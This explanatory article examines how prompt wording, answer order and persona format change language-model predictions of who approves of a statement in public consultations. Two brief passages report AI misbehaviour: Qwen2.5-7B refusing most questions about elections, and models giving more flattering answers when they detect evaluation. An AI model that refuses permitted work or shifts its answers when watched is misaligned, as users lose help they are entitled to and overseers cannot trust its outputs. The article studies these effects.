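# How prompt and persona wording change language-model predictions of who approves of a statement

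## How does a language model predict whether a participant would approve a statement?

An approval prediction is a language model's estimate of whether, or how strongly, a particular person would endorse a statement. A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict which words come next. If a researcher gives it a description of a person and a question, it can continue the text with the answer such a person would probably give. The organisers of some public consultations use these predictions in place of ratings that nobody has collected, and treat the number of favourable predictions as a measure of support.

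Some of these consultations concern AI itself. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) first piloted their method in *Generative Social Choice* on the question of how far chatbots should adapt their answers to individual users, with a grant from OpenAI's "Democratic Inputs to AI" programme. One statement in the pilot was that a chatbot should never deny a user's request. This is an AI norm, meaning a statement about how AI systems should behave or be governed that a consultation puts to the public for approval.

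### Why a consultation would predict approval

In an ordinary vote, somebody fixes the options in advance. Fish and colleagues give the example of the 2016 Brexit referendum, which offered the status quo or a clean break with the European Union. Intermediate arrangements may have had more support than either, but voters could not choose them. With a language model, participants can first describe their views in their own words, and the model then drafts statements that many of them might accept.

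No participant has rated the drafts, and collecting their ratings would be laborious because the method depends on writing many drafts and discarding most of them. With 100 participants, a pool of 20 drafts would require 2,000 ratings. Fish and colleagues therefore use a language model to predict how each participant would rate each draft.

Ratings are also missing when participants write all the statements themselves. On the online platforms Polis and Remesh, people submit short statements and evaluate those of others. According to *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026), each participant evaluates only a small fraction of the statements, so most of the possible ratings are missing. Predicting votes is one way to fill them in.

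### Personas and participant records

To predict a person's answer, the model needs information about that person. A persona is a description of a person in the prompt, usually a list of traits such as age, party and region. A participant record is what a real participant wrote, rated or voted on. Predictions based on personas support quite different claims from predictions based on participant records, even though the predictions can look identical.

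The persona method goes back to *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the term "silicon sample" for a set of simulated respondents. Argyle and colleagues used GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and large US surveys, including the 2012, 2016 and 2020 waves of the American National Election Studies. For each human respondent, they wrote a short first-person backstory with details such as ideology, party, race, gender, income and age, and GPT-3 completed the text with an answer.

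The text used to train GPT-3 does not represent the electorate, so the model's answers without backstories reflect the wrong mix of people. Argyle and colleagues used the backstories to replace that mix with the survey's. The estimated share for a vote V is the sum, over all backstories B, of P(V given B) × P(B in the survey). The model supplies the first factor and the survey supplies the second, so the estimate depends on how well the model predicts the votes of people with a given backstory.

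In one test, human judges read lists of four words describing Democrats or Republicans. They judged 61.7% of the human-written lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's lists to be written by humans. But Argyle and colleagues limited their claim to groups, writing that their idea does not imply that a model can simulate a specific individual.

Later work found the same limit. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 personas, each from the attributes of one European Social Survey respondent, and compared the simulated answers to 15 attitude questions with that respondent's own. Answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated average answer for people of the same profile, but at only 0.28 and 0.26 with the actual person's answer. Real respondents correlated at 0.44 with their own profile's average, so the simulated respondents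 were more typical than the people they described. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found that whole samples from a newer model, GPT 5.4, also still diverge meaningfully from human ones.

In a consultation, a language model given a persona guesses whether a type of person would approve a statement. A participant's record gives the model some evidence about the actual person whose approval the organisers want to count, and that person can dispute the prediction.

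### One prediction from start to finish

Fish and colleagues' method uses participant records and includes a discriminative query, DISC(i, α), which returns the rating that participant i would give to statement α. In the revised version of their paper, they apply the method to abortion, using surveys from August 2024 and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The record comes from a survey of 100 US residents. Each participant answered four background questions in free text: how often they think about abortion, whether it should be legal, where their beliefs come from, and which situations they find unclear. They then summarised their position in three sentences, rated five example statements on a seven-level scale, and explained each rating. The levels were "very poorly" (0), "poorly", "moderately", "well", "very well", "excellently" and "exceptionally" (6).

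To test the query, the researchers hide one of the five ratings and ask the model to predict it. The prompt opens with a system instruction, a general instruction that comes before the task material. In it, the researchers give GPT-4o the role of a text completion system that helps a user fill out an opinion survey. They ask the model to suggest the user's most likely answer and tell it that a correct guess saves the user time and effort. This wording already reflects three choices. They could have given the model the role of an analyst or of the participant, asked what the participant would think after reflection, or left out the remark about saving effort.

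The participant record comes next, as numbered questions and answers. The five free-text answers come first, followed by the four remaining ratings, each with its number, its label and the participant's explanation. The ratings serve as examples that give the model some evidence of how generously this person uses the scale. The writer chose which answers to include, their order, and whether to include the explanations. The writer also chose to supply the answers verbatim. For the step that drafts new statements, Fish and colleagues supply summaries instead, partly because summaries might reduce bias from a participant's writing style, a possible safeguard that the discriminative query lacks.

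Then the prompt presents the hidden statement with the question "To what extent does this statement capture your full opinion on abortion?" The participants had answered a slightly different question, "How well does this summary capture your viewpoint on abortion?" The prompt's version looks stricter, because a statement may capture somebody's viewpoint and still omit much of their full opinion. But participants had read in the survey that an ideal summary would capture all their thoughts and feelings, give their reasoning and be concrete, which brings the two questions closer together. It is hard to tell from the wording alone whether the difference affects the predictions.

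The answer format also involves choosing the number of levels, their labels, and their order from low to high. Four of the seven labels, from "well" upwards, are favourable. Fish and colleagues deliberately made the scale lopsided so that participants could distinguish statements they broadly accept from statements that match their views in detail.

The last choice concerns how to read the output. A language model works in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Here the relevant token is a digit from 0 to 6. Fish and colleagues do not simply take the most probable digit. They compute the expected rating:

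DISC(i, α) = 0·p₀ + 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + 3·p₃ + 4·p₄ + 5·p₅ + 6·p₆

where p₃, for instance, is the probability of the digit 3. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model assigns 0.05 to the digit 0, 0.10 to 1, 0.30 to 2, 0.35 to 3, 0.15 to 4, 0.05 to 5 and nothing to 6. The most probable rating is 3, but the expected rating is 2.60. Fish and colleagues prefer the expected rating because it produces fewer ties between participants.

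Using token probabilities also avoids relying on a single random draw. In the usual silicon-sampling procedure, researchers take one answer per persona and add the answers up. In one example from *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model gave the same answer in all 200 calls, although it correctly reported a 70–30 split when asked to describe the distribution. Token probabilities help only if the model spreads its probability over several answers.

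### How accurate the query was

Fish and colleagues hid each of the 100 participants' five ratings in turn and had the model predict the hidden one, which gave 500 predictions. The predictions missed the real ratings by an average of 0.93 levels (the mean absolute error), a little less than the step from "moderately" to "well".

When two true ratings differed, the query usually predicted which was higher. It ranked 86.7% of such pairs correctly, counting ties as half, while a constant guess would score 50%. The figure was 83.3% for pairs about the same statement, where knowing which statements are popular doesn't help, and 87.4% for pairs from the same participant, where knowing which participants rate everything highly doesn't help. Mistakes were rare when the true ratings were more than one level apart.

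This is good evidence that GPT-4o, in 2024, could infer a participant's leanings on abortion from a fairly rich record. But abortion is a favourable case, because Americans have argued about it for decades and the common positions will have appeared many times in a model's training data. A participant's views on chatbot personalisation, or another AI norm they first considered ten minutes earlier, may follow less closely from the rest of what they wrote.

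Ratings of the test statements were also easier to predict than they may appear. GPT-4o wrote all five statements itself, in a single call, with instructions to make each one broadly appealing. Two of them express similar pro-choice positions, and participants' ratings of those two correlated at 0.88. In 200 of the 500 predictions, the researchers hid the participant's rating of one of these two statements but left their rating of the other in the prompt.

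The test did not cover the new statements that the method drafted from the 100 participants' answers, because those participants never rated them. These are the statements for which a consultation needs predictions. Fish and colleagues recruited a second sample of 100 people to rate the final slate of five statements. The slate suited the new sample well, with a mean rating of 5.31 for the statement each person was matched to, but these ratings cannot show whether the individual predictions for the first sample were right.

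The accuracy figures also come from only one version of the prompt. No published study appears to have reworded the prompt while keeping the participants, statements and model the same.

### Other ways to ask for the same prediction

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) come closest to such a test in their sequel paper, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, for which they wrote two discriminative queries for GPT-4o. With the working query, which they use to select statements, the model gives two scores from 1 to 6, one for how far the user agrees with the statement and one for how many of the user's specific details it contains. They added the second score because they had noticed that language models tend to rate short, generic statements more favourably. With the evaluation query, which they use to judge the finished slate, the model writes out its reasoning in four steps before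 giving a single score from 1 to 6.

Boehmer and colleagues checked both queries against real votes from a Polis consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. They used the 51 participants who had cast at least five upvotes and five downvotes on other people's comments. Each query gave upvoted comments a higher average score than downvoted ones for 84% of these participants. Both queries did so for 39 participants, and only one of the two did so for another eight. The gaps that the two queries found between each participant's upvoted and downvoted comments had a correlation of just 0.13.

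This was useful to Boehmer and colleagues because the evaluation query could serve as a fairly independent check on the working query. It is more of a concern for a consultation that counts approvals, because two reasonable prompts that are equally accurate overall can disagree about which individuals approve. The comparison does not isolate the effect of wording, since the queries also differ in their reasoning steps and in how they compute the score, and five votes of each kind per person leave considerable noise. Still, Boehmer and colleagues warn that individual responses from GPT-4o "can be very prompt-dependent".

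In one prompt from *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), the model receives transcripts of what participants said and must give an agreement level from 0 to 100 and a score for its confidence. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) gives a small Llama model a participant's opinion, treats the new statement as a paraphrase of that opinion, and measures the probability the model assigns to each token of the paraphrase, instead of using a rating question. On abortion data from Fish and colleagues, covering 42 participants, the correlation between these scores and real ratings was "still somewhat low".

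| Query | Information about the participant | What the model estimates | How the output becomes a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish and colleagues | Free-text answers, earlier ratings, explanations | The rating the participant would most likely choose, 0 to 6 | Expected value over token probabilities |
| Boehmer and colleagues, working query | Any text by the participant | Agreement with the statement, and detail shared with it, each 1 to 6 | Averages weighted by token probabilities, with a deduction for missing detail |
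| Boehmer and colleagues, evaluation query | The same text | How fully the statement summarises the participant's opinion, 1 to 6 | The number written after four reasoning steps |
| *AI and Collective Decisions* | Transcripts | Agreement, 0 to 100 | The number written, with a confidence score |
| *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* | A written opinion | Probability of the statement as a paraphrase of the opinion | Average log-probability per token |

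### From predictions to a majority

A predicted rating of 2.60 is not yet a vote. To report support, the organisers must set a cutoff θ and count everyone whose prediction reaches it:

support for α = (number of participants with DISC(i, α) ≥ θ) ÷ (number of participants)

If the result exceeds one half, they can announce that a majority supports the statement. The algorithm of Boehmer and colleagues uses the same kind of count. At each approval level, it finds the participants whose predicted scores reach that level, selects the statement with the most supporters, and adds it to the slate if it has enough supporters for its length. Boehmer and colleagues prove that the slate stays approximately representative when the predictions contain errors, though the guarantee weakens as the errors grow.

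The same model output can count a participant as a supporter or not, depending on the counting rule. With the invented probabilities above and a cutoff of 3 ("well"), the participant does not support the statement if we use the expected rating, 2.60, but does if we use the most probable rating, 3. A third rule would add up the probabilities of all ratings from 3 upwards and count the participant as 0.55 of a supporter.

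The scoring formula can also change who counts as a supporter. Boehmer and colleagues subtract (6 − specificity) ÷ 5 from the agreement score. A statement with an agreement score of 5 therefore stays at 5 if it contains every detail of the participant's opinion, and falls to 4 if it contains none. With a cutoff of 4.5, the participant counts as a supporter only in the first case.

The cutoff for approval is debatable even when people, rather than a model, rate the statements. In the second survey by Fish and colleagues, 100 people each rated how well ten statements captured their viewpoint, and the median rating was "moderately". At least half of those ratings are approvals if "moderately" counts as approval, but at most half are if approval starts at "well". The survey also didn't ask people whether they approved of a statement, and a person may well vote for a policy statement that leaves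 out most of their reasons.

Fish and colleagues' procedure largely avoids the problem because it depends only on the order of the predictions. It assigns each new statement to the participants with the highest predicted ratings, so raising every prediction by the same amount would not change the slate. They also propose that in high-stakes settings, participants vote on the slate before anyone adopts it. A uniform shift can, however, change a majority count based on predictions. If a new wording raised every prediction by half a point, the share of correctly ordered pairs would stay at 86.7%, but every participant with a prediction between 2.5 and 3 would now count as a supporter at a cutoff of "well".

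## How much do question wording and answer order change a simulated opinion?

Small wording changes can shift people's answers by twenty percentage points, and survey researchers have measured such effects since the 1940s. An accurate simulation of human opinion should therefore shift too. Whether a particular shift in a model's answers is a fault depends on how people respond to the same change.

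### How far wording moves people

The standard method is the split-ballot experiment, in which researchers divide a sample at random and ask each half a different version of the question. In *Forbid Or Allow?*, Frankovic recounts the most famous example, which Donald Rugg published in 1941. Rugg asked half of an American sample whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should forbid them. In the first group, 75% would not allow the speeches, but only 54% of the second group would forbid them.

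Many AI norms could be worded with either "not allowed" or "forbidden." "Companies should not be allowed to train chatbots on private messages" and "Companies should be forbidden to train chatbots on private messages" describe the same rule, but the first might well get more support from the same public.

Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, report that another team found Rugg's effect in 36 replications across ten countries. The effect doesn't appear on every topic, though. In 1989, 34% of Americans would forbid a speech by an admitted communist and 35% would not allow it, and Frankovic describes double-digit gaps as the exception. Based on four experiments with 1,008 German adults, *Not forbidding isn’t allowing* attributes the gap to indifferent people, who answer "no" to both questions because they endorse neither a ban nor permission.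 According to *Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (2010), researchers more commonly attribute it to the extreme connotations of the wording.

Other changes have smaller effects, or effects that depend on who is answering. In a 1974 American survey, 65.8% of respondents would allow a speech against religion, and 71.7% would allow "the freedom" to make one. Silber and colleagues repeated this experiment with 23,370 people in 11 countries and found the effect in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not in the other six. People also tend to agree with whatever a question asserts, which is called acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of about 10% for this effect. The polling company YouGov found that in a grid of questions, answers matched respondents' ideology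 only when the word "ban" appeared in each item rather than in the heading above them.

Earlier questions also affect answers. In 1948, 37% of Americans said they would admit communist reporters to the country, but the share was 73% when interviewers first asked whether a communist country should admit American reporters.

### Paraphrases and typing errors

A paraphrase that keeps a question's meaning should leave answers almost unchanged, and people read past most typing errors. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses*, tested whether models' answers are also stable under such changes. They put 62 questions from the World Values Survey, each in its original form and eleven altered versions, to nine models 25 times, for a total of 167,400 simulated interviews. The models ranged from Llama-3.2-1B, small enough to run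 on a phone, to Gemini 1.5 Pro. The prompts contained no personas, so the study measures the models' default answers, not their predictions about particular people.

To compare the 25 answers to the original question with the 25 answers to an altered version, Rupprecht and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x) ÷ Q(x))

Here P(x) and Q(x) are the shares of answer x in the two sets, and the result is zero only if these shares are identical for every answer. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro often reached zero on more than half of the questions, while Llama-3.2-1B reached it on under 5% on average.

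Under this strict standard, a question counts as changed even if a model answers "very important" all 25 times with the original wording and 24 of 25 times after a paraphrase, a shift of only four points. The figures therefore measure how often answers changed, but reveal little about the size of the changes.

In most models, paraphrasing the whole question changed the answers more than replacing five words with synonyms. Random wrong letters changed them more than swapped letters, perhaps because people often swap letters when typing and the training data contain many examples. For eight of the nine models, combining a paraphrase with a reversed answer list changed the answers most. Answers also changed less on a four-point scale than on a ten-point one.

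Some of the paraphrases may have changed more than style. For example, one question asks how important family is. The original wording mentions all four answer levels, while the paraphrase mentions only the two extremes. The answer list below the paraphrase still contained all four, but people too might respond a little differently to a question that mentions only the ends of a scale.

### The order of the answers

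Survey respondents tend to favour early answer options on paper and late ones when an interviewer reads the list aloud. A model that tracked opinion might show a similar, modest effect.

Early models showed a much cruder one. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a US census survey, to 43 models. They shuffled the options, kept the letters in alphabetical order, and measured each model's preference for the letter A:

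A-bias = P(model chooses "A") − 1/k

where k is the number of options. An unbiased model scores zero, because every answer appears under "A" equally often. All the models had a substantial bias, and those with a few billion parameters or fewer often chose the same letter almost every time.

Averaging over all the orders removed the bias, but the answers of base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, then came out close to an even split on question after question. This happened even when the question was whether the respondent had given birth in the past year, to which most people answer no. The answers of instruction-tuned models varied more between questions. These were factual questions about households, not opinions, but the result suggests that balancing the order can remove a bias from a model's answers without making them informative.

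Rupprecht and colleagues found a preference for the last option in all nine of their models. When they moved an option from first to last place, Llama-3.1-8B chose it over 2,000% more often, or more than 21 times as often. The model must therefore have chosen the option less than 5% of the time when it came first.

Answer order still affects simulated opinions when the prompt includes personas. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) simulated respondents with the small model Phi-3-mini, reversed the answer scale for half of them, and found large shifts towards later options in every subgroup.

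The newest models are more consistent on some tasks but not on others. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) shuffled the options in every run, so a model unaffected by order would choose each position equally often. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026), models chose which of two attributes a future update should improve, then chose again with the order reversed. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of models' tendency to side with the user, tested order effects under several question formats.

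| Source | Model | Task | Effect of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Marginal Distributions* | Phi-3-mini, with personas | Survey questions | Mean answer differs by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* | GPT | Arms control, two options | Second option chosen 61.8% of the time |
| *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* | Claude | Arms control, two options | Second option chosen 54.7% of the time |
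| *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* | GPT and Claude | Another set with two options | Second option chosen 49.9% and 49.8% of the time |
| *The Assistant's Ideal Self* | GPT-5.6-Terra | Choice between two attributes | Winner changes in 18.8% of pairs |
| *The Assistant's Ideal Self* | Claude-Sonnet-5 | Choice between two attributes | Winner changes in 46.2% of pairs |
| *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* | gpt-5-mini | Yes/no questions | 23.3 points towards the last option |
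| *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* | gpt-5-mini | Open restatement | 15.8 points towards the first option |

The 61.8% share of second-place answers means that moving an option from first to second place raised its support by 23.6 points on average, slightly more than Rugg's gap between "forbid" and "not allow". Suppose the model chooses an option with probability a when it comes first and b when it comes second. With random order, the share of answers that land in second place is ½ + (b − a)/2, so b − a is twice the amount by which that share exceeds 50%. For Claude, the same calculation gives 9.3 points.

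The overall bias can also be small while many individual answers change. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* scores position bias from 0, where position makes no difference, to 1, where the model always picks the option in the same position. GPT-5.6-Terra scored 0.07 although nearly a fifth of its choices changed, which suggests that the changes went in both directions and mostly cancelled out. Claude-Sonnet-5 scored 0.45, so its changes went mostly one way. Changes that cancel out might be acceptable in a consultation that reports only a total, but if it also tells participants what they supposedly approve of, it will be wrong about many of them.

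The organisers also can't correct for order by subtracting a fixed amount, because the direction of the effect depends on the question format even within gpt-5-mini. Most of the other order effects in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* were small, and in the models' initial answers to each question, being listed first gave an advantage of only 2.1 points.

### Letters and numbers as labels

Replacing the labels "A" and "B" with "1" and "2", or removing them, should not change anyone's opinion. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models preferred the letter A even when it wasn't listed first, so some of the apparent order effect comes from the label. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, summarises earlier experiments that removed the labels and scored each option's text directly. On a knowledge test, a measure of how unevenly the model treated the options fell from 5.5 to 1.0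 for GPT-3.5 and from 28.7 to 13.7 for the small model Falcon-7B-Instruct.

Prompt instructions do not seem to remove the model's bias toward certain answer positions. *GYROval* reports that the bias persists when researchers tell the model that they have shuffled the options, or ask it to reason step by step. In one experiment, GPT-4 chose a single position up to 91.67% of the time, and the researchers removed the bias only by averaging over all 32 versions of the prompt. Answer labels may matter less now, since it made no difference which letter stood for which verdict in the newer models that *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* tested.

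### A midpoint or a "don't know"

Undecided people can choose a middle option when one is added, so some shift towards it in simulated answers is realistic. That shift can bring approval of a statement below half even if opposition doesn't grow. In an accurate simulation, the number of people who switch from each side would match the number in a real survey.

Rupprecht and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral-7B consistently gave answers closer to the centre when the scale had a middle option, as people do. The smaller models' answers shifted inconsistently or not at all. Without a "don't know" option, people who would have chosen it tend to choose the middle of the scale. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed this tendency weakly, and the larger models' answers barely changed.

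"Don't know" can also mean something different from a model than from a survey respondent. Qwen2.5-7B refused or gave an invalid answer in 91.3% of cases when asked about the conduct of elections, even with the original wording. Rupprecht and colleagues suspect a restriction on political content. If so, counting those answers as undecided citizens would misreport a developer's content rule as public opinion.

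An option's position also has some effect. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), the model chose "unknown" 92.58% of the time when it was listed first and about 95.3% of the time when it was listed elsewhere. Using one fixed order would have misstated the overall rate by only 0.21 points, but 7.8% of the items switched between "unknown" and a substantive answer when only the position changed.

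### Neutral, third-person and reversed questions

Some rewordings are meant to change the answer, because the original wording may lead people to say what sounds acceptable instead of what they think. In human surveys, researchers reduce this social desirability bias by asking neutral or third-person questions and by promising anonymity. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, tried four such rewordings on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4.1-mini.

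Researchers created 5,441 personas from eight traits in the 2020 American National Election Studies and asked each one ten questions from that survey. With the original wording, Llama-3.1-8B often gave the socially favourable answer for nearly every persona. GPT-4.1-mini gave almost identical answers for all personas on racial diversity and drug addiction, where real respondents disagreed widely.

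The rewordings worked as follows:

- The neutral version removed evaluative words and asked how "this respondent" would assess the matter.
- The reverse-coded version turned the question round, for example by asking for agreement that climate change is unrelated to severe weather.
- The priming version told the model to value logic and objectivity.
- The preamble asked for sincere answers and promised that nobody would judge them.

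Chapala and colleagues compared the simulated answers with the real ones by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

The divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, if the logarithms are to base 2. For GPT-4.1-mini, the average was 0.103 with the original wording and 0.079 with the neutral version. Priming raised it to 0.143 and the preamble to 0.148. On a yes/no question that splits people evenly, a divergence of 0.103 corresponds to a simulated split of about 85 to 15, and 0.079 to about 81 to 19, so even the best rewording left a large error.

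The neutral version also helped on some questions and hurt on others, which the averages don't show. For GPT-4.1-mini, divergence from people's answers fell from 0.254 to 0.186 on racial diversity but rose from 0.044 to 0.104 on income inequality. The neutral version improved nine of ten questions for Llama-3.1-8B and six for GPT-4.1-mini, but only two improved significantly for Llama-3.1-70B. Even if it works on average, a user can't tell whether it will make the prediction for a new statement more or less accurate.

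It is also unclear which part of the neutral version produced the effect. Chapala and colleagues changed the vocabulary and the grammatical person together, and where possible they asked about a policy instead of a social group. Asking about a policy may measure a different opinion, since a person can dislike a group and still support a policy that helps it.

Reversing a question should be the cleanest test, because once the scale is flipped back, the answers should match except for the gaps that people also show. GPT-4.1-mini's average divergence rose to 0.242, but Chapala and colleagues could reverse only six questions, and one of those reversals was flawed. The original asked about a man working while a woman looks after the home, and the reversed version asked about a couple sharing both tasks. A person could consistently approve of both arrangements, yet their answers would look contradictory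 after recoding.

Earlier work on acquiescence had a similar problem. Tjuatja and colleagues tested language models for this bias with 176 questions, but *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* objects that these were negative yes/no questions, to which a "yes" does not clearly signal agreement.

### When the meaning changes and the answer does not

A model could pass every test of paraphrasing by ignoring the details of the question. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested for this failure by changing a few words, sometimes a single letter, in 30 short descriptions of moral or immoral acts, so that the meaning changed a great deal. A sample of 374 Americans rated either the original or the altered versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and four models rated both.

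People rated cutting off a local elder's beard "to shame him" at −2.94, but at 0.48 when the wording was "to shave him". GPT-4o-mini rated the two versions at −3.90 and −3.82. People rated a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners at 2.60 and one to release rightfully convicted prisoners at −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini rated them at 3.86 and 3.81.

Across the 30 items, people's average ratings moved by 2.20 points, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and 1.18 for Llama-3.1-70B. Centaur, a version of that Llama model trained on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments, moved by 1.25. Every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher on the original items, but at between about 0.5 and 0.64 on the altered ones.

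Wording matters for AI norms because a single word, such as "may", "must" or "never", can change a norm's meaning. If a model predicts the same approval for "a chatbot may refuse a legal request" and "a chatbot must refuse a legal request", that consistency is not evidence of how much people support either statement.

The result has limitations. Some altered items were absurd, such as one about an elderly mosquito missing an elevator. The prompts also included examples of rated moral scenarios, which may have encouraged the models to treat each new item like the examples. Schröder and colleagues note that errors with negation have become less frequent in larger models, so current systems may do considerably better than these four. Still, the problem was not apparent from the high correlation on familiar questions.

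### Do simulated respondents show the human effects?

To predict how the public would react to a particular wording, a model would have to reproduce the effects that wording has on people. Tjuatja and colleagues tested this with pairs of questions, checking whether models' answers shifted in the same direction as people's answers in surveys and stayed the same under changes that people ignore. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues describe the response biases found in that study as generally not human-like. Rupprecht and colleagues found a partial match with human behaviour. Some models showed a midpoint effect, but omitting the "don't know" option did not consistently shift answers toward the centre.

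Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) asked in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* whether simulated respondents could help researchers choose among draft questions for the Baltimore Area Survey. For each of 1,271 residents, they gave GPT-4.1 the person's traits and 258 earlier answers, then had it answer 22 questions planned for the 2026 survey. They registered the predictions in July 2026, before anyone had answered, so the model could not have memorised the results.

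The predictions put the questions in roughly the right order by average answer, with a rank correlation of 0.71. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median error was 0.06, and 14 of the 22 predicted averages were within 0.10 of the real ones. But the simulated answers bunched together more than the real ones did. For example, 75% of simulated respondents expected to stay in their current home, compared with 30% of real respondents.

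Bafna and colleagues leave comparing alternative wordings of the same question to future work. Their results suggest that predicting wording effects would be hard. A median error of 0.06 is about as large as the 5.9-point effect of the word "freedom", so a model that accurate could easily miss the effect or predict one where none exists. Two versions of a question also differ much less than two questions about different subjects, so they are harder to rank.

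GPT-4.1 also predicted that only 4% of residents would know nothing about the neighbourhood of Homeland, when the real figure was 56%. If indifferent people cause the forbid/allow gap, a simulated sample in which nearly everyone has a view may not show it. This error is likely in simulated opinions about AI norms, because many people have never thought about those norms.

### Why simulated answers move

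The evidence is strongest for position and label biases, because researchers can change only the order of the options or their letters and observe a different answer. The two biases are often hard to separate. For instance, Rupprecht and colleagues say they renumbered their reversed scales, but in their example each number moves with its option.

Such experiments do not explain why position matters. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* cites a proposal that order matters mainly when a model is uncertain between its top choices. This is consistent with answers being more stable on short scales, and with *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, where 82.7% of item-model pairs produced the same answer in all 33 draws. If the proposal is right, order will most affect predictions for participants whose views are hardest to infer.

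Developers also train models to avoid offensive answers, and Chapala and colleagues think this is why models favour socially acceptable ones. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* offers some support. In personality tests, models gave more flattering answers when a prompt contained ten questions instead of one, apparently because the longer list made it clearer that they were being evaluated. Larger and more recent models had the stronger bias. The preamble's promise not to judge the answers may have backfired for a similar reason, by raising the subject of judgement. However, Chapala and colleagues acknowledge that a model may also choose the safe answer because it lacks information about what a group believes.

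Schröder and colleagues propose that models give similar ratings to similarly worded statements with different meanings because they generalise from similar text more than from similar meaning. The ratings they collected fit this explanation, but they did not examine the training data or the models' internal workings. The evidence is strongest for the two GPT models. For Llama-3.1-70B and Centaur, the correlations between ratings of the original and altered statements did not differ significantly from the human correlation after correction for multiple tests.

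## How much does the description of the simulated person change the answer?

The writer of a persona prompt chooses which traits to include and their order and format, and can also have a model add a life story. People do not read a description of themselves before they answer a survey, so any shift caused by the description's order or format is an error. Changing a trait, such as age from 20 to 70, should change the prediction, but only by as much as the answers of real 20- and 70-year-olds differ.

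### One person in three formats

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, reviewed 47 papers that simulate personas and found three common formats. Thirty of the papers addressed the model directly, 14 described the persona in the third person, and four used an interview. For a Hispanic woman in the United States, the prompts look roughly like this:

- Direct address: "You are a Hispanic woman who lives in the U.S. How would you answer this question?"
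- Third person: "Think of a Hispanic woman who lives in the U.S. How would she answer this question?"
- Interview: The prompt contains a short script. An interviewer asks about gender, race and place of residence, and the interviewee replies "I am a woman", "I am Hispanic" and "I live in the U.S." The interviewer then asks the survey question, and the model writes the next reply.

The papers also described the traits in different ways. Some used an explicit label ("a Hispanic woman"), some used a structured one ("race/ethnicity 'Hispanic' and gender 'female'"), and some gave only a name, such as "Ms. Garcia", and left the model to infer the traits from it.

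Lutz and colleagues tested all nine combinations of the three formats and three kinds of signal on five open models, the largest being Llama-3.3-70B. The models wrote self-descriptions and social media profiles for 15 groups, defined by race or ethnicity and gender. They also answered 100 questions from surveys by the US polling organisation Pew Research Center, but only for eight groups, because the survey data did not cover Middle Eastern or nonbinary respondents.

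The prompt format greatly changed the self-descriptions. All the prompts were in English, but OLMo-2-32B wrote 98.8% of its self-descriptions for Hispanic personas in another language when the prompt used the third person and an explicit label. The share was 2.3% with a structured label and zero in the interview format. Using names or the interview format also led to fewer words that set a group apart from white or male personas, such as "heritage" and "resilience".

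The differences were much smaller for the survey questions. Lutz and colleagues measured the Wasserstein distance between simulated and real answers, which is how far answers would have to move along the scale for the two distributions to match. For OLMo-2-7B, the model closest to the human answers, the average distance was 0.12 when the prompt used an interview with explicit or structured labels, and 0.14 for the other seven prompts. Random answers scored 0.25. On a yes/no question scored 0 or 1, a difference of 0.02 means the simulated share is two percentage points closer to the real one. These are averages over many questions, so the format may matter more for a particular question.

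Lutz and colleagues recommend the interview format, although it made some models more likely to refuse or to answer as an AI assistant. They also cautiously suggest using names, but names did not improve the survey answers in OLMo-2-7B, and some surnames common among Black Americans misled the models into describing people living in France. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study by Giorgi and colleagues in which explicit traits worked better than names, and reports few consistent findings on format in general.

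Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B differed most from human answers, and both did worse than random answering. Llama-3.3-70B gave a single option a probability above 0.999 in 88% of cases. It often predicted the majority's answer correctly, but it would predict near-unanimous agreement in a group that was split 60–40. If another format then made the other option more likely, the model would predict that almost the whole group chose that option instead.

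### The order of the facts

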